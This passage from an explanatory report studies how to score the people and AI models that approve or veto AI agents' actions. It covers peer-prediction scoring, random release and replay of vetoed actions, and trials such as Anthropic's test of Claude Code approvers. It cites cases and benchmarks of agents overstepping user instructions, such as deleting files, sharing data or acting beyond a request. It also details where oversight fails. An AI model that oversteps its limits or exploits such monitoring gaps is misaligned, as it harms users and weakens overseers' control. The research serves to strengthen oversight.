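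When no label is available, Liu and colleagues make one from the forecasts. They pick another person who judged the same case and draw the label "harm" with the probability that person stated. They infer the average error rates from how often one, two and three people give the same case that label, so each case needs at least three people. In a pool of overseers like B, any one person would label about 311 of 10,000 requests "harm". Any two would both give that label to about 16 requests, and any three to about 5, so the estimated error rates would depend on a handful of requests.

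In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) take a less statistical approach. They recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into independent groups, and reward each person for coming close to another group's median forecast. People who expect the other group to look hard for the right answer should do the same.

People who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who receive a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They would win it by agreeing on zero without doing any research, just as they would by agreeing on a carefully researched 500 million. In the model, easy answers no longer win the prize if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the research. For overseers approving AI actions, the easy answer is "safe", and a lazy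 overseer who always gave it would rarely stand out.

### Tests against later outcomes

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on the third year of the Good Judgment Project, using 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. They took pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions and tried to identify the better one from 30 of those questions. Using proxy scores, they were right an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% using Brier scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores were slightly more accurate than outcome-based scores, probably because a group estimate varies less by chance than a single yes-or-no outcome. That could be an advantage with rare harms, where most outcomes provide very little information about an overseer, but only if the group's estimates are good.

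Liu and colleagues used 14 datasets, seven from geopolitical tournaments and seven from MIT studies with questions on subjects such as state capitals and art prices. Surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with the true scores in nine of them. The average number of answers per question ranged from 18 to 1,301 across the datasets, far more than an approval request would get. When the researchers cut this to four or five, the correlations fell, although they stayed above 0.5 in more than half of the datasets. Proxy scoring lost less accuracy and produced more of the very high correlations under the Brier and logarithmic rules.

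Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring as an incentive. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on real outcomes, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that nobody would score their forecasts. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale.

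| Basis of the reward | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 |
| None | 433 | −0.34 |

The first two groups were about equally accurate on this measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person considered likely, the group rewarded for real outcomes did slightly better. The trial suggests that people do about as well when they aim for an expert panel's answer as when they aim for the truth. It is weaker evidence that closeness to the panel's answer identifies the best individuals, which is what an organisation scoring overseers would need it to do.

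None of these tests involved events as rare as one in 500. No such test is possible for questions that never resolve. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores to reward predictions about whether scientific findings would replicate, including findings that nobody would retest. The paper acknowledges that, without the true answers, the researchers could not say much about whether they had found the best experts.

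### When the whole group is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward an error that most of the group shares and penalise anyone who avoids it. Suppose an agent asks to run a setup script, and four of five overseers see nothing unusual and state a 0.1% probability of harm. The fifth opens the script, finds a command that may delete the backups, and states 30%. If the organisation scores each person against the plain mean of the other four, the fifth gets a proxy score of 0.089 and the others get about 0.006. Lower is better, so the only person who noticed the danger ranks last. If the script does delete the backups, the fifth overseer's true Brier score is 0.49 and the others' are almost 1.

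More reports would not solve this if the new overseers also failed to open the script. Surrogate scoring corrects for mistakes that people make independently, but it would treat a danger that nearly everyone misses as a safe request. Liu and colleagues state that no method can guarantee honest reports without access to the truth if people can coordinate their answers on shared side information. A misleading line in the approval prompt could unintentionally serve as that information.

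Karger and colleagues' own work shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020 they asked two teams of proven forecasters to estimate US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies' effects on deaths that year very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecasts were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. A forecaster who predicted the true numbers would probably have received a poor reciprocal score. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

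Karger and colleagues' main reply is to choose the reference group carefully. Forecasters with a good record are less likely to share a bias, so there is less reason to shade an answer towards that bias. An organisation would first need other evidence of which of its overseers are good, and seniority is a poor substitute. Miller and colleagues warn that employees who know something about how the boss thinks will drift towards saying what the boss would say.

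Another reply is that in a large team, one person is rarely the only one with a useful piece of information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has found it should use it. This reply is much weaker with three overseers, because the same 10% chance means the other two will both miss the command in the script 81% of the time. Letting overseers discuss requests would spread the information, but it would also make their mistakes dependent on each other, and surrogate scoring requires independent mistakes.

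On any one request, Prelec's method can reward a mistaken minority as well as a correct one. It may be more useful to treat disagreement as a reason to investigate. Miller and colleagues suggest bringing in an outside expert when patterns of ratings look suspicious. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest having outside judges evaluate forecasters' written reasons. An expert who read the fifth overseer's reason could open the script and see who was right. Karger and colleagues propose measures based on other forecasters' judgments to supplement measures based on outcomes, not to replace them.

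The objection is serious, but the scores can still be useful when the group is often wrong. In the seven MIT datasets, the majority answer was right on only 58% to 76% of questions. Nine datasets had correlations above 0.8, and only seven datasets came from outside the MIT set, so at least two of the nine were MIT datasets.

### What a pool of overseers would need

An organisation could get several judgments of the same request without delaying the agent by sending a random 10% of past requests to two more overseers, who would judge them from the stored record without seeing the original decision. That would increase the number of reviews by 20%. Surrogate scoring also assumes that cases are similar enough for the same error rates to apply, so the organisation would have to analyse payments and shell commands separately.

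Independent judgments are harder to get. Overseers working on separate screens can't copy each other, but they still read the same prompt and the same explanation from the agent, and have probably had the same training. Giving the additional reviewers the full script, or a different tool for inspecting it, would do more to make their mistakes independent than adding another person with the same prompt.

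Known error rates are the least realistic requirement if ordinary overseers supply the labels. An organisation could measure the rates with planted cases, which are test items with a known right answer mixed into real work. But to estimate a 3% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need about 28,000 requests known to be safe. As the earlier calculation showed, an error of 0.2 points could nearly triple the apparent base rate.

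Better labels would help far more than better estimates of the error rates. Suppose an expert with time to investigate misses 10% of dangerous requests and raises a false alarm on one safe request in 2,000. If 0.2% of requests are dangerous, surrogate scores based on the expert's labels would need about 1.4 times as many requests as scores based on true outcomes, instead of 47 times. The expert would still have to review many requests to find more than a few dangerous ones.

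## Scoring vetoes, whose outcomes never happen

An expert who investigates a vetoed request can only judge what the action would have done. To avoid relying on such judgments, an organisation could score overseers only on the actions they approve, which have actual outcomes, but this rewards overseers for vetoing anything uncertain.

Suppose 688 of the 9,688 requests that overseer B approved looked slightly odd, and 4 of the 8 dangerous requests B missed were among those 688. The table shows what happens if B starts vetoing all 688 too.

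| | B as before | B also vetoes the odd requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 9,688 | 9,000 |
| Harmful actions per 10,000 approvals | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| False alarms | 300 | 984 |
| Total cost (50 per miss, 1 per false alarm) | 700 | 1,184 |

B's record on approved actions now looks almost twice as good, but the total loss is higher than if B had approved everything (1,000). Scoring stated probabilities has the same problem. If B gives each group of requests the right probability, the average Brier score on approved requests improves from 0.00082 to 0.00044. An overseer who approved only the 100 most routine requests would probably have a perfect record, but would have blocked 9,880 safe actions.

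### When a forecast decides what happens

Suppose an organisation vetoes every request when the overseer puts the probability of harm above 2%. An overseer who believes the probability is 1.5% can state 3%, and because the request is vetoed, nobody will find out whether the overseer was wrong. Researchers have studied this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each option and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one.

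Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit from solar and 2/5 from wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. The company will pay the expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it picks. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, which is the worse investment by the expert's own estimate, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

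Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty an expert's uniquely best policy if the decision maker always picks an option by a fixed rule. Chen and colleagues prove that for honesty to be uniquely best in a decision market, every option must have some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts forecast. In their proof, two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker is certain to reject. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, so the same report is best for both, even though it can be honest for at most one of them.

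With approvals, an action that never runs is known to do no harm, so only the forecast of what happens if it runs needs testing. The condition then requires every request to have some chance of running, even one the overseer is sure is dangerous.

Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker can make this chance as small as it likes, provided it divides the score by the chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others, unless the assistant gives the less likely questions proportionally more weight. For an overseer, if r is the probability that a request runs, the score is:

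Brier score ÷ r if the action runs, and 0 if it does not

Suppose the organisation releases a fraction r of vetoed requests at random, divides the Brier score of each released request by r, and scores the rest 0. The expected score is then r × (Brier score ÷ r), which is the ordinary Brier score. If r is 5%, the overseer who believes the chance of harm is 1.5% expects a score of 0.0148 for stating 1.5% and 0.0150 for stating 3%. Lower scores are better, so the overseer no longer gains by exaggerating. But individual scores become very uneven. An overseer who states 30% scores 0 in the 95% of cases where the request isn't released, 1.8 if it is released and runs safely, and 9.8 if it is released and does harm.

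Two methods can avoid random decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that competition between forecasters can remove the incentive to steer the decision, if one forecaster's gain is always another's loss. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that a fixed rule can work when people report without seeing each other's answers, because nobody can be sure which decision will follow. The second method would fail where a single veto blocks an action, since an overseer would know that reporting a high enough probability would block it. Neither method reveals what a vetoed action would have done.

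*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that experts forecast a substitute outcome, and *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists this as a known workaround. The decision maker must be able to observe the substitute whichever option it picks. For an approval request, the substitute could be an expert's verdict or the result of running the action in a copy of the system.

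### Rewarding the decision instead of the forecast

An organisation could also score only the overseer's decision, not the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an option and predicts its result, for a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. They show that rewarding accurate predictions can lead to bad recommendations. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad option has only one possible outcome. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest expert expects 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one. Rewarding overseers for accurate predictions would favour vetoes even more strongly, because the result of a veto is always known.

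Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule can safely reward an expert for honestly recommending an option and, as for the outcome, for honestly reporting only that option's expected value to the decision maker. Rules that do this work like shares in the decision maker's project, and no expert may profit from the project's failure. An expert who holds shares wants the project to succeed and so recommends the best option. If the price rises with each share the expert buys, the expert stops when the next share costs more than it seems to be worth, and the stopping point reveals the expert's estimate of the expected value.

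A simple version for overseers gives 50 penalty points for every harmful approval and 1 for every veto, whether or not the veto was justified. Overseers minimise their expected penalty by vetoing when the chance of harm is above 2%, which is almost exactly the threshold that minimises total cost. A, who approves everything, would get 1,000 points, B would get 712, and the more cautious version of B would get 1,200. An organisation could calculate these penalties from an ordinary approval log once it knew which approvals had caused harm.

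The charge gives overseers a good reason to decide well, but it is a poor measure of skill. B's charge would be 712 points whether 12 of the 312 vetoed requests were dangerous or none were. An equally skilled overseer with a safer queue would have a smaller charge.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) shows that it can be impossible to encourage good decisions and identify the better-informed person at the same time. In the model, a decision-maker repeatedly accepts or rejects risky projects while an adviser recommends what to do. One of them knows everything the other knows and more. An observer sees only the outcomes of accepted projects and scores each round to work out who is better informed. The decision-maker and the adviser care only about winning this test.

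Such a test can identify the better-informed person if both choose at the same time. But with two options, no test that identifies the better-informed person can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, which tossing a coin would also achieve. One test that works when the adviser speaks first shows why. It gives no points if the decision-maker rejects a project. If they accept it, they gain points when the adviser's recommendation proves wrong and lose points when it proves right. A better-informed decision-maker can therefore win by accepting a project that the adviser recommended but they expect to fail.

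If the decision-maker goes first, no scoring test works, because an adviser who knows that a rejection was a mistake cannot prove it. Nor can a colleague who reviews a veto after it is made. Real overseers care about more than winning a test, and Babichenko finds that tests more complicated than averaging a score over all rounds allow a much better compromise. Even so, an organisation that uses an approval log to choose its overseers should not assume that the same score will make them decide well.

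### Releasing vetoed actions at random

Some companies let rejected cases through to see what happens. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how the payment company Stripe tests a model that blocks likely fraud. In his invented example, the model scores a million payments and would block 100,000 of them. Stripe lets through a random 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Since the sample is one in 20, the model must have caught about 80,000 frauds. It missed another 10,000 among the payments it didn't try to block. Its hit rate is therefore about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

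This is inverse-probability weighting, in which each observed case is weighted by one divided by its chance of being observed. That chance can vary from case to case, and Manapat recommends releasing a larger share of payments near the blocking threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those with the highest risk scores. The log has to record the original decision, the final action and the probability of release so that analysts can calculate the weights later.

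Random release works much worse for a single overseer. If an organisation released 5% of B's 312 vetoed requests, about 16 actions would run, and on average 0.6 of them would be dangerous. The table shows the possible results, assuming the organisation already knows about B's 8 misses.

| Dangerous actions released | Chance | Estimated number of dangerous vetoes | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
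| 0 | 54% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 34% | 20 | 71% |
| 2 | 10% | 40 | 83% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 60 or more | 88% or more |

The estimated number of dangerous vetoes is unbiased, since it averages 12 over many repetitions. But it is nearly useless for judging B, because more than half the time it is zero. The estimated hit rate is biased, averaging about 34% when the true rate is 60%.

A longer record would make the estimate more precise, but only slowly. B would have to answer about 250,000 requests, which would take roughly 20 years at 50 a day, to bring the standard deviation of the estimated number down to a quarter of the true number. Releasing half of the vetoed requests would give almost that precision after 10,000 requests, but 6 of the 12 dangerous actions B stopped would run. At a 5% release rate, combining the records of 100 overseers like B would give a good estimate of the group's hit rate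 but would not show which of them were skilled.

Releasing fewer of the most suspicious requests reduces the harm but makes the estimate noisier, because a dangerous request released with a probability of one in 1,000 counts as 1,000 dangerous requests. *Proxy Forecasting* makes the same objection to decision markets, where tiny probabilities make rewards highly variable and worst-case losses large.

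If a harmful action counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, releasing 5% of B's vetoed requests would on average do 30 units of harm and save 15 units of false alarms. The information gained may be worth the net loss of 15 units. Stripe can treat the fraud it lets through as a business expense, for which Manapat imagines a budget of $10,000 a month. With AI agents, the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the experiment, so random release is defensible only where the organisation can undo or contain the harm, for instance when the request is to delete files that have a tested backup.

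This restriction limits what the organisation can learn. If it never releases requests to publish customer data, weighting cannot correct for their absence, because their chance of release is zero. The estimated hit rate would cover only reversible actions, and an overseer who is good at spotting the dangerous ones among these may be worse at spotting dangerous actions that are irreversible.

### Replaying what the overseer stopped

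An organisation can sometimes run a vetoed action in a simulation or a copy of the system. Waymo has done something similar with the test drivers who take over from its automated cars when they see a problem. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what would have happened if each driver had not taken over. They gave the car's software the recorded position, speed and sensor data from the moment before the takeover, and calculated where it would have steered the car. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, they also modelled how that person would have reacted.

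The data covers 6.1 million miles with a person behind the wheel and 65,000 miles without one. Waymo's cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added 29 that takeovers had probably prevented. More than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to contact, but this isn't a false-alarm rate, because drivers took over for many reasons other than safety. In 8 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit a Waymo car that had stopped, so not all 18 were misses by the people at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive", partly because the result depends on how quickly the simulated drivers react.

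AI agents that work entirely on computers are easier to replay. An organisation can save the files and databases before a risky action, then later run the agent on restored copies, with and without the intervention. If it repeats this several times, the difference in average damage between the two sets of runs estimates the intervention's effect.

### ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this method to score AI models as supervisors of other AI agents. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they handle compensation for late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. An automatic checker compares the final state of the records with the correct result, down to the cent for refunds. Before each replay, the program repeats all the agent's earlier actions and checks that they produce identical responses.

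A supervisor watches a recorded run and has to decide before every irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email. It can let the agent proceed or replace the action with one of its own, but it can intervene only once per run and doesn't know whether the run will fail. After an intervention, the agent continues on its own five times. For comparison, the program restores the same state, carries out the agent's original action and lets the agent continue another five times. The score is:

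success rate after the intervention − success rate after the original action − 5 points for intervening

The comparison is necessary because agents sometimes recover on their own. When a related test restarted failed runs from a random step without changing anything, the agents succeeded 28% of the time. Without the second term in the score, a supervisor would get undeserved credit for those recoveries.

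Five supervisors each watched 87 runs, of which 62 would have failed without intervention and 25 would have succeeded. The table gives success rates in percentage points. The net score covers all 87 runs and includes the penalty for intervening, but the effect on failing runs excludes it.

| Supervisor | Net score (95% interval) | Effect on failing runs | Interventions in 62 failing runs | False alarms in 25 succeeding runs |
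|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 (21 to 38) | 45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 (19 to 36) | 43.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 (14 to 30) | 35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 (12 to 28) | 32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 (11 to 26) | 30.6 | 62 | 3 |

All five supervisors prevented some failures, but their intervals overlap heavily. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only 3 of the 10 pairwise differences were statistically significant, and the difference between the top two was not. The supervisors' ranking stayed the same when Canale and Soulis changed the penalty for intervening to 0, 10 or 20 points. False alarms did almost no damage because the agents usually completed the task anyway.

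A score based on hits alone would have been misleading. The supervisors intervened in 95% to 100% of the failing runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the lowest percentage, had the highest net score. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run but often too early. In 81% of those interventions it made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterward.

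GPT-6.1 Sol was better at correcting failed runs afterwards than at supervising them live. In a separate test on the same 62 failing runs, the model had the full record of each run, including the fact that it had failed, and could correct any one step. Its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised live. The difference of 14.5 points has a 95% interval of 5 to 23. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests.

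The same test provides evidence about scoring people by agreement. Canale and Soulis ranked 13 models by how often they picked the step that most of the others blamed for the failure. GPT-6 Astra ranked first by agreement but eighth by repair score, which measures how much a model's corrections helped. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. Neither ranking is precise, and none of the 78 pairwise differences in repair scores was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

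### Replay with human overseers

The scoring method would work the same way for human supervisors, who could watch the same 87 runs and face the same choices. The models made between 746 and 964 decisions each, so a person who needed two minutes per decision would take about 25 to 32 hours. The test would also show whether people who explain failures well are good at preventing them, which matters to an organisation that picks overseers for their skill at investigating incidents.

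The models' results are weak evidence of how people would perform, partly because people get tired. The experiment also did not test whether a supervisor stays alert when almost everything is safe, since 71% of its runs were heading for failure, while only 0.2% of requests were dangerous in the example with B. The supervisors had to choose a replacement action as well, so their scores combine noticing a problem with fixing it, whereas an ordinary veto requires only noticing it.

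An organisation could apply the method to its own approval log. For each of B's 312 vetoed requests, it would restore the saved state and run ten continuations, five in which the agent carries out the action and five in which the action is vetoed. That comes to 3,120, about half as many as Canale and Soulis ran in their whole study. The runs after a veto matter because the agent may do the same damage another way, in which case the veto achieved nothing.

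If replay worked perfectly, it would show that 12 of the vetoed requests were dangerous. Adding the 8 known misses would give B's hit rate, 12 out of 20 or 60%, without harming real users. Replay would not make dangerous requests more common, so a hit rate based on only 20 of them would still be imprecise.

### Where replay goes wrong

The same action can cause harm in one run and not in the next, because agents behave partly at random. If an action leads to damage in 20% of continuations, there is a 33% chance that none of five attempts will show it. If it does so in 1% of continuations, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. Canale and Soulis avoided much of this difficulty by dropping the 40 of their 143 candidate runs whose outcomes were not stable enough when replayed. An organisation that wanted to score every veto could not do the same.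 The model's provider may also update it, so that last month's agent is no longer available to test.

The copy also has to match the original closely. The simulated retailer's records form a single data structure that a program can restore exactly, but a real agent may use several databases and services run by other companies. An organisation could save the state of its own systems at every approval request, but not the state of those outside services. For example, if a vetoed setup script would have downloaded code from the internet, the server may offer different code by the time of the replay.

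Someone also has to decide what counts as damage. The checker in ReplayRCA could compare each result with the correct one because the program that generated each task also generated the answer. For a real request, an expert would often have to inspect the final state. This is easier than predicting an action's effects, but it takes time and the expert can still make mistakes.

Effects on outsiders are the hardest to reproduce. A copy can show that an agent would have emailed a customer's address to the wrong person, but not what that person would have done with it. Waymo's simulations predict how other drivers behave over a few seconds, whereas the harm from a data leak can appear much later. Replay is therefore most useful for changes to an organisation's own files and records, and least useful for messages, payments and published data. These are also hard to take back, which makes them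 poor candidates for random release.

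## People approving the actions of AI agents: a trial, usage records and surveys

An organisation that writes a dangerous request itself already knows that the request should be vetoed, so it doesn't need to release or replay anything. In 2026 Anthropic tested people approving the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 of 1,053 people vetoed a clearly dangerous command, a hit rate of 13.6%.

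### The trial

The testers were paid professionals recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

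Anthropic put the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which a language model checks each action in place of the user.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester vetoed | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers vetoed only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, about 5%, so adding their vetoes would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. The EDPS definition requires oversight to improve the decisions. The testers' vetoes would have been a large improvement on having no check, but would have improved auto mode's results very little.

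Early in a session, testers vetoed about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they vetoed about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates for testers come from different people. If the command appeared at a random point, the drop shows the effect of a long session. Otherwise, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when the command would appear.

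Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the trial in the article that announced auto mode as the default. The testers had little to lose because none of the files in the test environment were theirs. Someone protecting their own company's database might do better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### One dangerous request per person

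With 1,053 answers, the group's hit rate is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. But the trial does not measure any one tester's skill. The result would be the same if every tester had a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, or if 13.6% of them caught every dangerous command and the rest caught none. An employer who hired the 143 successful testers would be hiring exactly the skilled ones in the second case, but would do no better than choosing at random in the first.

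Showing each tester a second dangerous command would help distinguish these possibilities. If everyone had the same 13.6% chance of catching each command, about 20 testers would catch both, whereas if some testers always caught them and the rest never did, 143 would. Measuring one person well takes many more cases, which is why airports continually plant them in routine work.

The trial also gives no false-alarm rate, and without one the hit rate could reflect almost any level of skill. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts overall. If the testers vetoed safe commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, compared with 2.1 and 0.8 for overseer B. That would make them less skilled than B and more reluctant to veto. Their d′ would be 1.5 if their false-alarm rate were 0.5%, but only 0.2, barely better than guessing, if it were 10%.

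Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test of the automated check. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The article calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

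### Safe twins

One way to measure false alarms is to pair each dangerous task with a safe one. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 such pairs, built to test automated approvers. Both tasks in a pair have the same files, user request and command, but in the dangerous one the tool that the command runs also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. The other task is designed to be safe, so any veto of it is a false alarm, and nobody has to judge whether the veto was reasonable.

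Without the twins, the test would have made some approvers look better than they were. TS-Guard, a model that rates the risk of proposed actions, blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the twins, so its vetoes gave no indication of which commands were dangerous. The researchers' own approver blocked 61.8% of the twins when it saw only the conversation and the command. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the system and gave the approver a report of the effects. With this report, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the twins.

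Anyone who reads only the command sees no difference between these twins, so even an excellent overseer would have a d′ of zero unless they opened the tool. A test for people needs pairs that differ in something the overseer can see or look up. For example, the dangerous request could delete the folder with a project's source code, and its twin could delete a folder of temporary files.

In a trial like Anthropic's, the vendor could show the dangerous command to a random half of the testers and its twin to the other half, at the same point in the session. With about 526 people in each half, the margin of error on a 13.6% hit rate would be about 3 percentage points instead of 2. Showing both commands to everyone would give more data, but some testers would recognise the second as a variation on the first.

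Overseers would probably raise false alarms more often on twins than on ordinary requests, because a twin is meant to look alarming. An organisation could therefore use twins to measure whether overseers can tell real danger from apparent danger, but it would need ordinary requests to estimate how much work its overseers delay.

### Experiments that counted both kinds of error

Two experiments from 2026 measured people's hits and false alarms. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices.

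Each volunteer used one of four approval prompts, with 20 people per prompt. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient, and the third added the user's instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but arranged them around the combined effect of the steps. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from each group's pooled answers.

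| Approval prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 s |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23 s |
| With instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 s |
| Arranged by effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 s |

Volunteers with fuller prompts were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also more willing to veto. Greater willingness alone, with d′ still at 1.3, would have raised the hit rate from 45% to about 57%. The rest of the increase, to 76%, reflects better discrimination. The fourth prompt's advantage over the third may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference in unsafe approvals runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more. But results varied enough across the four prompts that an organisation should not compare overseers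 who work with different prompts.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8.

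These hit rates are three to six times the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial, but the populations, requests and conditions all differed. In the two experiments, 50% and 39% of the requests deserved a veto, and judging them was the participants' only job. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and encountered one dangerous command per session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper without data of its own, argues that using an agent while also overseeing it is one reason users stop paying attention. An employer who tests overseers without distractions and with many dangerous requests will probably overestimate the share they would catch at work.

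### Disagreement about what is dangerous

Yan's participants approved some of the 7 unrequested actions far more often than others. Those who decided on every action approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's trip only 21% of the time. It is debatable whether the airport call was excessive, and counting it as helpful would raise this group's hit rate from 60% to 68%.

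Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to measure such disagreement with a model of reviewers instead of real ones. A language model played three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and sorted 125 actions of a coding agent into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Turan then calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

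κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The three characters' labels had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. The cautious character called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. An overseer who vetoed exactly the 38 actions the pragmatic character did not call safe would have a hit rate of at most 48% by the cautious character's labels.

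These numbers depend on how Turan described the characters and on the choice of actions, which deliberately included many borderline cases. They do not estimate how often human experts disagree. An organisation could estimate that by having several experts label the same requests independently. It could also test only requests that every expert considers dangerous, much as Anthropic did by using clearly dangerous commands, but the scores would then not measure an overseer's judgment in borderline cases.

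### What an approval rate reveals

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article, and concludes that many users are probably clicking by reflex. The trial is much stronger evidence for that conclusion than the approval rate, which can be high for good and bad overseers alike. Overseer B stops 60% of dangerous requests but has about the same approval rate as someone who vetoes 3% of requests at random and so stops only 3% of the dangerous ones. If 0.2% of requests are dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.8% of all requests.

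An automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, can also have a high approval rate. In a sample of OpenAI's own traffic from March 2026, the automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the agent's restricted working area. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the sample may have contained few bad requests, but the same is true of most approval queues.

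Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of its plans for carrying out a whole task. This shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they ignore permission prompts, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene in an agent's work, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is much easier to notice in a plan than in a single command.

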